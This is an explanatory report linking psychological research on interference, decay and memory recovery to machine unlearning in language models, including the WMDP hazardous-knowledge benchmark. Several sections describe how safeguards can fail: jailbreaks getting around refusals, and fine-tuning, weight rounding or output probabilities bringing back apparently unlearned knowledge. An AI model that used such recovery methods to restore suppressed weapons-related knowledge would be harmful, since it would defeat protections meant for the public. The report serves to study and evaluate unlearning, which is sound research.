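# Interference, decay and the reversibility of machine unlearning

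## What are interference, decay and machine unlearning?

Interference and decay are two explanations of forgetting. According to interference theory, a person fails to remember something because other memories get in the way. According to decay theory, the stored memory itself has faded. Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for making a trained AI model lose something it learned, such as private data, a copyrighted book or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The theories of forgetting are relevant to unlearning because material that a model has apparently unlearned often comes back after a little more training. Psychologists have measured half-forgotten material since the 1880s, and much of their vocabulary also applies to models.

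### Forgetting in people

Suppose someone moves house and gets a new telephone number. The thought "my home number" is a cue, the number that comes to mind is a response, and the learned link between them is an association. After the move, the same cue has a second response, the new number. This second response is called a competitor, and it can come to mind instead when the person tries to recall the old number.

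Psychologists call it retroactive interference when learning the new number makes the old one harder to recall, because later learning affects earlier learning. In proactive interference, the old number makes the new one harder to learn or recall, so somebody filling in a form might write the number of their previous house. Some interference is useful, since, as the encyclopedia entry *Interference and Forgetting* points out, a person trying to recall a current number gains nothing from recalling the previous one as well.

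Laboratory studies of interference often use word pairs. In an example from Kliegl and Bäuml (2021), *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition*, volunteers learn one list that includes *house–rent* and then another that includes *house–lease*. Later they see *house* and try to produce one of the two responses. This is called the A–B, A–C design because one cue (A) is paired first with one response (B) and then with another (C). In a control condition, the two lists have no words in common (*earth–round*, then *table–cook*). Recall is usually worse when the lists share a cue. Since the same time can pass in both conditions, fading alone does not explain the difference.

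Decay is the loss of a memory's stored basis over time, even when nothing competes with it. The psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the classic statement of it in his 1914 "law of disuse", which says that unused connections grow weaker. In *Interference theory*, a history of the field, MacLeod judges that interference is probably the main cause of forgetting. He allows that decay may contribute, but it is very hard to isolate because experimenters cannot remove everything that might interfere from a person's day.

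Someone who fails to recall a word may still have it in memory. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called a memory available if it is still in storage and accessible if the present cue retrieves it. They played word lists once to 929 high-school students in the Toronto area, with each word or group of words under a category heading, such as bomb and cannon under weapons. Half the students then wrote the words they remembered on blank lines, while the other half used sheets that showed the headings. On a list of 48 words in 48 categories, students with headings recalled about 35 words and students without them about 16.

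Both groups had heard the same list under the same conditions, so they must have stored much the same amount. The blank-sheet group had stored the extra words but could not recall them. Guessing explains little of this difference. On a 24-word list where the headings helped far less, students still gave about three additional answers each with the headings, and Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that fewer than 0.2 of those would have been correct by chance. They did not rule out that some words had decayed, but they warned that failing to recall a word is poor evidence that it is no longer stored. Koriat (2000) gives the everyday example of an acquaintance's name that a person cannot recall at first but remembers later or recognises among other names.

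Teaching the material again is a different kind of test, and it can pick up traces that recall misses. Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced it in 1885. Savings is the effort a learner is spared the second time:

savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

In an example from Murre and Chessa's *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* (2023), someone who relearns a list in half the original time has savings of 0.5. Savings of 0 means that relearning took as long as learning did, and savings of 1 means that the person still knew the whole list. Ebbinghaus needed 1,270 seconds on average to learn a set of nonsense-syllable lists he had never studied. Sets he had gone through 32 times the day before took him 863 seconds, a saving of about a third. Without the unstudied lists for comparison, nobody could tell fast relearning from fast learning.

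Savings above zero shows that something survived, but not whether it is an intact memory blocked by a competing one or the faint remnant of a decayed one. Murre and Chessa prove that if memory strength grows in proportion to study time, savings equals the fraction of the original strength that remains, however well the person first learned the list. Ebbinghaus's data fit that assumption closely, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for a machine.

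### What a language model stores

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. It computes each prediction using adjustable numbers called weights, and most current systems have billions of them. During training, the program predicts the next word of a passage, measures how far off it was, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times.

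A model holds knowledge "in its weights" in the sense that training makes it tend to continue certain texts in certain ways. For example, it learns to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without anyone entering that fact in a particular place. Many of the weights behind this tendency also contribute to other answers.

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from a model's finished weights and uses a smaller set of examples, chosen for a purpose such as polite conversation or legal drafting. In its plain form, it adjusts the existing weights, often only slightly, without adding new parts to the model. If a model answers a question differently after fine-tuning, it is impossible to tell from the new answer alone whether the weights no longer support the old answer at all, or still support it but something newly trained outweighs it.

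The psychologists' terms fit fairly well here. A question is a cue and an answer is a response. A fact is available to a model if the weights still contain what is needed to produce it, and accessible if the current prompt elicits it.

### What unlearning is meant to achieve

Researchers who want a model to unlearn something first divide the data into a forget set, whose influence they want to remove, and a retain set, on which the model should still perform well. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Retraining from scratch on everything else would produce such a model, and unlearning is an attempt to get the same result with less compute.

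Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set this standard out formally. Let D be the full training data, F the forget set and R what is left of D without F. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data yield different weights, and the comparison has to be between distributions of models. Unlearning is exact if

distribution of Unlearn(model trained on D, F) = distribution of Train(R)

and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below some tolerance τ. Researchers may measure that distance on the weights or on the model's behaviour, and several measures are reasonable. One common choice, borrowed from privacy research, requires that for any set of outcomes S

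Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. With ε and δ close to zero, an observer could hardly tell which of the two models was which.

Under this standard, if a fact in the forget set also appears in the retain set, a correctly unlearned model should keep it, because the retrained model will learn it. A model that refuses every question near the topic reveals nothing, but it still fails because the retrained model would not behave that way. The standard covers abilities as well as facts. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and must now undo it. Blocking the original problems would not be enough if the model kept the general skill it had gained from them.

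Retraining the largest models is usually too expensive, so researchers use substitutes such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before training on the forget set. They can also borrow Ebbinghaus's approach. In a relearning test, they fine-tune the unlearned model and measure whether the forgotten knowledge returns. Fine-tuning on the forgotten facts could teach them anew, so careful researchers test the model on forgotten facts that were not in the relearning data. The return of those facts is called held-out recovery. As a baseline like Ebbinghaus's unstudied lists, researchers give the same fine-tuning to a never-learned control, which is a model trained without the forget set. The control's improvement shows how much of the unlearned model's improvement is new learning.

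### Hazardous knowledge and the WMDP benchmark

Unlearning first attracted interest as a response to privacy law, and was later applied to hazardous knowledge for a different reason. Developers mainly prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, but users can get around refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that even a jailbroken model can't reveal knowledge it doesn't have. Developers could instead filter dangerous documents out of the training data, but someone with access to fine-tuning may put the information back. Li and colleagues therefore proposed unlearning as a final step before a company serves a model whose weights it keeps private. If the weights are public, the developer can't ensure that unlearning is the final step, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further.

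Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to measure progress. It is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and it cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover knowledge that borders on or leads up to the dangerous material, because publishing the material itself would help attackers. Li and colleagues also held back 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive to release. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biosecurity questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that WMDP scores track dangerous knowledge.

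Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. One method that Li and colleagues tested lowered the biosecurity score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although the losses were heavy in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the target. The forget set consisted of related papers and documents and did not include the test questions. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses the same setup, and WMDP remains the usual benchmark.

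Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge an attacker needs. They do not take a high score as proof of danger, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Tulving and Pearlstone's warning applies to the low scores, since failing a multiple-choice test shows only that the questions, as asked, do not retrieve the answers. To address this gap, Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in the model's internal activity and ran an automated jailbreak, but neither method recovered the knowledge. However, Yoon and colleagues cite later work on unlearned models in which a small amount of fine-tuning, or just rounding the weights to save memory, exposed information that had seemed forgotten.

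### One word, several meanings

Psychologists were using the word "unlearning" 75 years before computer scientists took it up. In 1940 Arthur Melton and J. M. Irwin proposed that competition explained only part of retroactive interference, and that learning a second response also weakens the first association. Arnould's thesaurus entry, *two-factor theory of interference*, still defines the theory by these two causes, though Wixted (2004) reports that the body of explanation it belonged to had unravelled by about 1970. This report uses "associative weakening" for the psychologists' idea and "unlearning" only for the machine procedure. Associative weakening is a supposed mechanism by which new learning weakens an old memory as a side effect, whereas unlearning names a goal that a method might reach by weakening the old association, training a competitor or in some other way.

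Even computer scientists disagree about what counts as machine unlearning. In a paper subtitled *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (large language models), Yoon and colleagues argue for reserving the term for methods that aim to match a model retrained without a precisely specified set of data, called the forget set. Most work on hazardous knowledge doesn't meet this definition because it has no such set. A developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making must decide whether to remove only step-by-step instructions or much of ordinary chemistry too. This is a policy decision that no list of documents can settle. Yoon and colleagues therefore say that the WMDP benchmark measures the suppression of a capability, and they would rather call such work suppression, editing, obfuscation or alignment.

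They acknowledge the objections that many products need only a model that does not disclose certain things, and that retraining a frontier model for comparison is often impractical. They would accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if each came with a stated guarantee and a test of it. For hazardous knowledge, their complaint seems right about the evidence but less decisive about the goal, because a developer worried about weapons would not be satisfied with a retrained model that had picked up the same facts from the retain set. Yet a model's failure to reveal those facts when questioned is too weak a guarantee wherever an attacker can fine-tune the weights. The broad usage is now too common to drop, so "unlearning" here covers any method researchers call unlearning, with the retrained model as the standard for whether anything has been removed.

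Some of these methods train a new response over the old one. Others resemble decay because they shrink, randomise or replace weights. *Interference and Forgetting* draws a related contrast between computer memory, where an overwritten item is gone, and human memory, where an inhibited item still exists and is easy to relearn. A language model runs on a computer but does not keep its facts in separate files, so it is not obvious whether an unlearned fact is blocked or gone. Another question is whether we can use the theory of forgetting to find out.

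## Do people and animals lose a memory when a new one competes with it?

New learning usually leaves an old memory in place but makes it harder to recall. Sometimes it also seems to weaken the memory itself. Psychologists reached this view after several decades of experiments, and they still disagree about how much forgetting each effect explains.

### Time alone is a poor explanation

In 1924 John Jenkins and Karl Dallenbach tried to separate the effect of time on memory from the effect of what people do in that time. Two students lived and slept in the laboratory. They memorised lists of nonsense syllables and took a test one, two, four or eight hours later, after either sleeping or going about their day. Both forgot far less while asleep. After eight hours they recalled roughly half the syllables if they had slept and about a tenth if they had been awake. If memories simply faded with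 time, sleep should have made no difference. Jenkins and Dallenbach blamed forgetting on "the interference, inhibition, or obliteration of the old by the new" (as quoted by MacLeod), but did not try to say which of the three it was.

Two students are a small sample, but later work supports the basic result. Fenn and Hambrick (2012) taught volunteers word pairs and tested them 12 hours later, after they had either slept or stayed awake. Those who slept forgot fewer pairs.

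In 1932 John McGeoch used the sleep study to attack Thorndike's law of disuse, arguing that time itself cannot cause forgetting. *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting* (Wixted, 2004) compares this to ageing, in which the body deteriorates because of processes that take time, not because of time itself. McGeoch attributed forgetting to interference from other learning and to changes in cues or surroundings between learning and recall.

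A year earlier, McGeoch and McDonald had published an experiment that supported the role of interference. *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* (Cox, Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers learned a list of adjectives until they could recall it perfectly once, then either rested or learned something else. The delay was always the same, but the volunteers forgot more adjectives when the new material more closely resembled the original list.

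These arguments count against time itself as a cause of forgetting, but some bodily process could still wear memories away over time. Wixted notes that McGeoch doubted this too but could not rule it out. Yet according to Melton's *Implications of Short-Term Memory for a General Theory of Memory* (1963), McGeoch was the first to propose that associations, once formed, are permanent.

### Why psychologists added a second factor

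If old associations are permanent and people forget them because a competing association is stronger, they should often give the competing word by mistake. Someone who learned *house–rent* in one list and *house–lease* in a second should often answer "lease" when asked for the word from the first list. Psychologists call this error an intrusion.

In 1940, Melton and Irwin had volunteers learn a list of nonsense syllables, practise a second list for between 5 and 40 rounds, and then return to the first. More practice on the second list made the first harder to recall. Intrusions, in which volunteers mistakenly gave syllables from the second list, accounted for only a small part of the forgetting and became rarer after heavy practice. Melton and Irwin called the cause of the rest "Factor X" and identified it with associative weakening. In their account, responses from the first list come to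 mind while people are learning the second, turn out to be wrong, and weaken because nothing rewards them.

However, a fall in intrusions need not mean that competition has fallen. A person can think of "lease", realise that it came from the wrong list and say nothing. Someone who has practised the second list 40 times should be especially good at telling the lists apart. Psychologists therefore needed a test in which the two responses did not have to compete.

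In 1959, Barnes and Underwood tested whether people lose old associations when they learn competing ones. Volunteers learned eight pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, then practised new adjectives for the same syllables for 1, 5, 10 or 20 rounds. At the test they saw each syllable and tried to give both adjectives. Delprato explains in a thesis on this kind of test that people have no time limit, so it should matter little if they mix up the lists or if one response temporarily dominates the other. As practice on the second list increased, volunteers recalled more of the new adjectives and fewer of the old ones. After 20 rounds they recalled nearly all the new adjectives but only about half of the old.

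Melton thought this result made associative weakening more credible, but it is not evidence of erasure. According to MacLeod, Barnes and Underwood compared the loss to extinction in animals, where a response becomes less likely but the animal has not forgotten it. Melton similarly described the interference theory of 1963 as treating memory traces as irreversible, even though it included associative weakening.

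Martin reported in 1971 that recall of an old response and recall of the new one were independent. This was a difficulty for the idea that each new association weakens its own predecessor. If learning *house–lease* weakens *house–rent*, people should have the most trouble recalling "rent" when they have learned "lease" well.

In 1968 Postman, Stark and Fraser proposed response-set suppression, in which a learner suppresses the whole first list together rather than pair by pair. This stops first-list words from coming up when the learner has to answer with words from the second list. The suppression continues after the learner has finished the second list, so all the first-list words are hard to produce when the experimenter asks for them again, even though the links from the cues to those words may be unharmed. The suppression then wears off with time.

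Unlike associative weakening, this account predicts that people should do well if the experimenter supplies the words from the first list and asks only which word belongs with which cue. Postman and Stark gave such a multiple-choice test in 1969 and found little retroactive interference. Heine had similarly found in 1914 that interference was strong when people had to recall nonsense syllables but absent when they only had to recognise them. The account's weakness was that nobody specified how a learner suppresses an entire list. John Anderson and Gordon Bower argued in 1972 that suppression was unnecessary. In their model, people tell the lists apart by the context in which they learned each one, and this becomes harder as they encounter more contexts.

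There is also evidence that people suppress individual responses. Hulbert and Anderson (2020), in *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?*, taught 32 students pairs such as *moss–north* and then *moss–damp*. The students next practised recalling "damp" from *moss* up to 12 times. In the final test, the cue for "north" was either *moss* or a related word from outside both lists, shown with the first letters of the answer.

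The forgetting also appeared with the new cue, which should have avoided the problem if the only cause was a weak link from *moss* or interference from "damp". When students in a second experiment reread *moss–damp* instead of recalling it, no forgetting appeared with the new cue. Hulbert and Anderson infer that the effort of retrieving one response inhibits its rival. Kliegl and Bäuml describe such inhibition as lowering an item's level of activation in memory. This changes the old memory itself, though not necessarily permanently.

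### Recovery with time, cues and relearning

If a memory is only blocked, it should return when the block is removed. In 1948 Underwood taught people two lists with the same cues, one straight after the other. Five hours later they recalled the second list better than the first. After two days they recalled both equally well, because they had forgotten some of the second list but no more of the first. In 1963 Koppenaal tested seven delays, from one minute to one week. People recalled the second list better than the first at delays shorter than 24 hours, but not at longer ones. Psychologists call this spontaneous recovery, a term from animal research.

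In Underwood's result, people stopped forgetting the first list but did not remember more of it after two days than after five hours, so "recovery" overstates what happened. Cox and colleagues describe an account by Alan Baddeley in which decay alone produces the same pattern. Suppose the first list has a strength of 40 and the more recent second list a strength of 80, and both lose half their strength every few hours. After two halvings, the strengths are 10 and 20. The gap has shrunk from 40 to 10, so the first list is at less of a disadvantage, but it has not regained any strength. Cox and colleagues accept that this account explains a good deal with few assumptions, but they doubt that decay can be the whole explanation.

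Stronger evidence comes from people who fail to recall a memory and later succeed without studying it again. Fenn and Hambrick counted such cases and found that over the 12 hours their volunteers gained some pairs and lost others, with the sleepers gaining more. A few gains could be luck, but a pair that someone misses in the morning and recalls in the evening must have been available all along.

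Better cues can reduce interference, as a delay can. In 1971 Endel Tulving and Joseph Psotka gave volunteers up to six lists, each containing words from several categories. When people tried to recall all the words without help, they remembered fewer from a list the more lists they had studied after it. Most of this interference disappeared when Tulving and Psotka gave them the category names.

MacLeod describes a related experiment on proactive interference by Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle in 1972. People memorised four sets of three games. Memory usually gets worse from set to set, because the earlier sets interfere with the later ones. The first three sets were all outdoor games and the last was indoor games, but people did not notice the change for themselves. Those who learned of it only when the test began still recalled the last set better than people who never learned of it. The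 hint came too late to affect how they had studied the games, so it must have helped them find what they had already stored.

Neither experiment fully settles what happens in the A–B, A–C design. Tulving and Psotka's result shows that people can lose access to a whole group of words without losing the words themselves, which fits response-set suppression well. It is weaker evidence that an individual link survives when its cue gains a competing response, because their category names, unlike the cue *house*, had not acquired new responses.

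Relearning can reveal memories that recall and recognition tests miss. In experiments during the 1970s, Thomas Nelson taught people to associate numbers with words and tested them weeks later. For some of the pairs they could neither recall nor recognise, he had them relearn the original word, and for others he gave the number a new word. People learned the original pairs more easily. The old word might have made the new one harder to learn, rather than the original pair being easier to relearn, but either explanation requires some trace of the old pair to remain. Failing a recognition test, which is usually easier than a recall test, therefore doesn't show that a memory has gone. As with any savings in relearning, the surviving trace may have been faint.

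### Why extinguished fear returns

Animal experiments provide the clearest evidence that suppressed learning can come back. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone just before a mild electric shock until the tone alone makes it freeze. In the second stage, called extinction, the experimenter plays the tone repeatedly without the shock, and the rat gradually stops freezing. Extinction resembles the A–B, A–C design because the tone is the cue (A) and "no shock" (C) competes with "shock" (B).

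The freezing can return in four ways:

- In spontaneous recovery, it returns when time has passed since extinction.
- In renewal, it returns when the rat hears the tone somewhere other than the place where extinction happened.
- In reinstatement, it returns after the rat receives a shock without the tone.
- In rapid reacquisition, the experimenter pairs the tone with the shock again and the rat learns faster than it did originally.

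After extinction, a rat can start freezing at the tone again after a delay, a change of room or a shock given without the tone. None of these pairs the tone with the shock again, so some of the original association must have survived. Rapid reacquisition is the animal equivalent of savings, but it doesn't always occur. In 1989, Bouton and Swartzentruber described procedures in which animals relearned slowly after extinction.

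Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017) report wide agreement in *The computational nature of memory modification* that extinction does not simply erase the original association. They cite Mark Bouton's explanation that the animal forms a second memory, that the tone is safe, which competes with the first. This is close to interference theory. On his account, each memory is tied to the time and place of learning, so a change in either can bring the fear back.

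It would be a mistake to conclude that extinction leaves the original association untouched. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, show how fear can return even if extinction destroys part of the association. They use a standard model of conditioning in which every cue has a weight *w*. The animal's expectation of a shock is the sum of the weights of all the cues present, or zero if the sum is negative. After each trial, the weight of each of those cues changes as follows:

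w ← w + λ × (actual shock − expected shock)

Here the actual shock is 1 or 0, and λ is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If the tone is the only cue, extinction reduces its weight to zero and nothing remains to recover. The model can do more than this, though its critics often assume otherwise. A rat also notices the room, and Paskewitz and colleagues include it as a cue.

Suppose, for example, that training in room A gives the tone a weight of 0.8 and the room a weight of 0.2. Extinction then begins in room B, which has a weight of 0. The rat expects a shock of 0.8 and gets none, so the weights of the tone and room B fall by equal amounts until they sum to zero, with the tone at 0.4 and room B at −0.4. The tone keeps half of its association, but the rat no longer freezes because room B now acts as a safety signal that cancels it.

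If we ignore what the rat learns between tones, the model gives these expectations for a test in a different room:

| Extinction in | Test in | Weight of tone | Weight of test room | Expected shock |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Room B | Room A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Room B | Room C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Room A | Room B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

In the last row, the tone and room A start with a combined weight of 1.0, so each has to fall by 0.5 for the total to reach zero. The tone therefore loses more of its weight than in the other rows. This agrees with experiments, in which renewal is weakest, and sometimes absent, when training and extinction happen in the same room.

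The simple model does not explain everything. In one experiment, animals went through extinction with two cues, each in a different room, and later showed more fear if the experimenter swapped the rooms. Both rooms had become equally safe, so the animals must have learned something about which cue went with which room. To explain spontaneous recovery, Paskewitz and colleagues also need to assume that safety associations decay with time and threat associations do not, so decay, which is usually used to explain forgetting, here explains why an old memory returns.

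Some procedures seem to affect the original memory more directly. Gershman and colleagues discuss experiments in which rats and people encountered the feared cue once, waited between ten minutes and an hour, and then went through extinction. These subjects later showed less fear than subjects who went through ordinary extinction. The researchers suggest that an animal forms a new memory when it infers that the safe trials and the original shocks have different causes, and revises the old memory when it infers that they have the same cause. Encountering the cue once before extinction makes revision more likely. Older and stronger memories are harder to change in this way.

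### How much is really lost?

Zhang, Tang and colleagues found some of the best recent evidence for associative weakening in people. In *Beyond Retrieval Competition* (2025), they had 78 undergraduates study two lists of pictures paired with verbs. Some pictures appeared in both lists, with a different verb in each, and others appeared only once. At the test, students saw a picture and chose between two verbs from the same list, so the competing verb was never an option. Suppressing the first list as a whole should not have mattered much either, because both options came from it.

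For pictures in the first list, students chose correctly 81% of the time if the picture had appeared only once and 75% if it was later paired with a second verb. Guessing would give 50%. If students guessed whenever they did not know the answer, they knew about 62% and 50% of the pairs, so later learning reduced the number they knew by roughly a fifth. Students showed no such loss for pairs from the second list, although they took longer to answer when the picture had appeared before.

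This result is hard to reconcile with the multiple-choice test of 1969. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning the second list reorganised and weakened the earlier associations. They acknowledge that some competition may have remained, since the newer verb could still have come to mind. They also tested everyone in the same session, so nobody knows whether the loss would have lasted until the next day.

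Four experiments by Cox and colleagues give a reason to question whether people lose a memory when a new one competes with it. People learned pairs such as *knee–bone* followed by *knee–bend*. Learning the second word made the first harder to recall on an immediate test, but not on a test about a day later. By then, the first word intruded more often when people tried to recall the second.

In two of the experiments, Cox and colleagues also asked some volunteers studying the second list to point out each changed pair and recall its original word. A day later, these people remembered the original words better than words whose cues had never been paired with a second response. Learning a new response to an old cue can therefore strengthen the old memory if it makes people retrieve that memory. Because Cox and colleagues measured recall, their result could reflect either fading suppression or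 Baddeley's converging decay. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' test after a day would help distinguish these explanations.

Older research casts doubt on both weakening and recovery. Wixted reports that Slamecka found no weakening of previously acquired associations in 1966. The classic theory's claim about recovery also failed a test. Ordinary words have many associations from everyday life. If learning a list weakens those associations and they later recover, they should interfere with memory of the list, and people should forget words faster than meaningless strings of letters. In 1960, Underwood and Postman compared the two over a week and found that people forgot them at the same rate.

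Wixted thinks that the A–B, A–C design captures forgetting in the laboratory better than forgetting in daily life. In his view, a new memory is fragile until it stabilises, and almost any mental activity before then can damage it, even if the activity involves different cues. This would explain why sleep helps people remember nonsense syllables, which have little in common with the events of an ordinary day. It would also explain why eight hours of sleep improved memory for both the old and the new responses to the same cues in a 1967 experiment by Ekstrand. If Wixted is right, interference often damages the memory itself before it has stabilised, and recall can fail without a competing memory.

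Decay also has modern defenders, some of whom regard it as an active process that clears out obsolete memories. *Survival of the Fittest* (Baumann, Crawshaw and McFadyen, 2019) looked for decay and interference in the same experiment. People saw 200 photographs of scenes. Half came from categories with ten pictures each, such as bedrooms or beaches, which created a lot of interference. Each of the other 100 came from a different category. Either immediately or a week later, people tried to tell the scenes they had seen from similar new ones.

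Interference made the pictures harder to recognise but slowed later forgetting. Over the week, accuracy for indoor scenes fell by about 14 percentage points with low interference and 5 with high interference. For outdoor scenes, it fell by about 15 points with low interference and 10 with high. Baumann and colleagues suggest that competition during learning leaves fewer but longer-lasting memories. However, they measured decay as the loss over a week in which their volunteers also saw other rooms and landscapes. New interference could therefore have caused some of that loss, which is the problem McGeoch raised in 1932.

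The evidence supports a two-factor theory of forgetting, in which memories compete at recall and the old association also weakens somewhat. Suppression may also cause recall to fail. The claim that human and animal memories are "suppressed, never erased" is therefore too strong. Behavioural tests could also hardly disprove it, because however many times recall fails, another cue, a longer delay or relearning might still reveal the memory.

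## What does each theory predict for a model that has been made to forget?

Interference theory predicts that unlearned knowledge returns when further training reintroduces the old associations, but not when it reintroduces the ones that replaced them. Suppose a model answers "1948" when a user asks in which year the World Health Organization began, and a developer trains it to answer "1949" instead. The two answers now compete for the same cue. Training the model on "1949" again should deepen the forgetting. Training it on "1948", or on other facts that the developer suppressed at the same time, should bring the old answer back, because it reintroduces old associations that compete with "1949".

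Interference theory also predicts that a model will recover the old facts without seeing them again if the competing answer weakens, or if a different question or setting retrieves "1948" more strongly than "1949".

If unlearning has erased the fact, the model can only learn it afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure by imagining that the organisation had really begun in 1949 and that the model had learned that date. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the final weights should not differ predictably between the imagined case and the real one. In symbols,

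I(U(θ), Y) = 0

which means that the weights after unlearning, U(θ), carry no information about the answer Y. The definition only suits facts that a model could not guess from its other knowledge.

### The arithmetic of competition

The Search of Associative Memory model, or SAM, shows how a competitor can block a memory without changing it. Raaijmakers and Shiffrin (1981), in *Search of Associative Memory*, proposed that a cue selects one of the memory traces linked to it according to a ratio:

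probability of selecting a trace = strength of that trace / summed strength of all traces for that cue

A person usually has more than one cue, such as a question and the room they hear it in. SAM multiplies a trace's strengths for each cue, which favours traces that fit all of them. The person must then reconstruct the word from the selected trace. The chance of success depends on that trace's own strength, so a weak memory can fail even without a competitor.

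Mensink and Raaijmakers (1988), in *A Model for Interference and Forgetting*, applied SAM to the A–B, A–C design. In their simulation of Barnes and Underwood's experiment, more practice on the second list reduced recall of the first, even though nothing weakened the first-list associations. Barnes and Underwood had given people time to produce both responses, which was supposed to remove competition, but in SAM the responses still compete because people have to find each one among its rivals. The result therefore doesn't require associative weakening, although it had persuaded many psychologists that weakening occurs.

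A language model chooses between answers in much the same way. It gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

probability of an answer = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all answers

If we treat e^(score) as a trace's strength, the softmax is SAM's ratio rule, and adding scores is equivalent to multiplying strengths. But the softmax has no reconstruction step. Its probabilities always add up to 1, so the model produces some answer even when it has no relevant information.

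Suppose the model has to choose between ten years. "1948" has a score of 5 and each of the other nine has a score of 0. Since e^5 is about 148 and e^0 is 1, the model answers "1948" with probability 148/157, or 94%. A competitor with a score of 0 is no different from the other wrong answers. The table shows what happens when the scores change.

| State of the model | Score of "1948" | Score of "1949" | Recall of "1948" |
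|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 5 | 0 | 94% |
| Competitor raised | 5 | 9 | 1.8% |
| Competitor removed again | 5 | 0 | 94% |
| Competitor raised further | 5 | 11 | 0.25% |
| Original erased, no competitor | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Original weakened, competitor removed | 2 | 0 | 45% |

A model that had never learned the date would pick it 10% of the time by chance. Recall of 1.8% is below chance, so other answers must be outcompeting "1948", but this does not show that the old association survives. If unlearning had erased "1948" and also left "1949" with a score of 9, recall would be even lower, at about 0.01%.

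The losing answers are more revealing, because someone who can see the model's probabilities could sometimes use them to detect a surviving fact without any relearning. With a score of 5, "1948" remains 148 times as likely as any of the eight other losing years, however strong "1949" becomes, whereas after erasure it is no more likely than they are.

Some unlearning methods lower the old answer's score without training a particular replacement. If the score of "1948" falls to −3 and the others stay at 0, recall is about 0.6%. Only differences between scores affect the softmax, so leaving "1948" at 5 and raising all nine competitors from 0 to 8 would give the same result. This result also fails Deeb and Roger's test for erasure, because an observer could identify the right answer by its unusually low probability. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports similar over-forgetting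 on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. It compares each unlearned model with one retrained without the facts, using a standard measure of how far two sets of predictions differ. Methods that suppress answers produced differences of 0.7 to 1.2 units, compared with about 0.1 for methods meant to restore the model's earlier predictions.

Real training would lower the score of "1948" while raising that of "1949", rather than leave "1948" at exactly 5 while "1949" rose to 9. The usual training rule raises the score of the new answer and lowers every other score in proportion to that answer's current probability. "1948" starts at 94%, so it loses the most. If each score could move independently, six training steps of size 1 would take "1948" from 5 to 1.9 and "1949" from 0 to 4.0. After that, "1948" would fall more slowly because the model would rarely give that answer. Training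 a competitor should therefore have an effect between pure competition and full erasure, weakening the original association without fully erasing it, much as extinction removes part of the tone's weight in the model described by Paskewitz and colleagues.

### Relearning some of the forgotten facts

Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn 100 facts. A researcher then fine-tunes it on 80 of them and tests it on the other 20. Interference theory predicts that the model will recover those 20 only if the same mechanism suppresses all 100 facts.

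If every fact has its own competitor, such as a different wrong date for each event, then training on 80 facts weakens 80 competitors. The other 20 keep their scores, and recall of each held-out fact remains at 1.8%. If instead a single response, "I don't know", blocks all 100 questions with a score of 9, relearning 80 facts weakens that response for every question. If its score falls to 3, recall of the held-out facts rises to 84%. This second case resembles response-set suppression in people, where a learner suppresses a whole list at once.

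Deeb and Roger acknowledge that relearning might miss facts if a model hid each one in a separate part of its weights. They tried to build a model that hid individual people's birthdays, but relearning some birthdays still exposed others. They are unsure how well this result applies to more natural cases. So if relearning some facts fails to recover the rest, that alone is weak evidence that the rest were erased.

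Studies of people also give reason for caution about this prediction. Raaijmakers and Shiffrin designed SAM partly to explain why people who see some words from a list as hints recall fewer of the remaining words than people who see no hints. But in a 2001 experiment, people who relearned part of a scrambled keyboard layout also improved on letters they had not relearned. Similar experiments have had mixed results.

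Held-out recovery can even occur without a competitor. Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, studied simple networks whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, so that the same weights store every association. They made the networks forget by adding random noise to the weights. When a network relearned some associations, its weights moved closer to their old values, and the others usually improved too. In their main case, the average improvement is

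share of error removed on held-out associations = number of associations relearned / number of weights

Relearning 90 associations removes 90% of the error on the rest in a network with 100 weights, but only 9% in one with 1,000. A language model has billions of weights, so if this formula carried over, relearning a few hundred facts would do almost nothing to reverse random damage spread across all the weights. If the model also recovers much of what it wasn't retrained on, that suggests unlearning made a change common to the forgotten facts, which a few examples can reverse. The proof covers only linear networks, and Stone and Jupp warn that it may not apply to some nonlinear ones.

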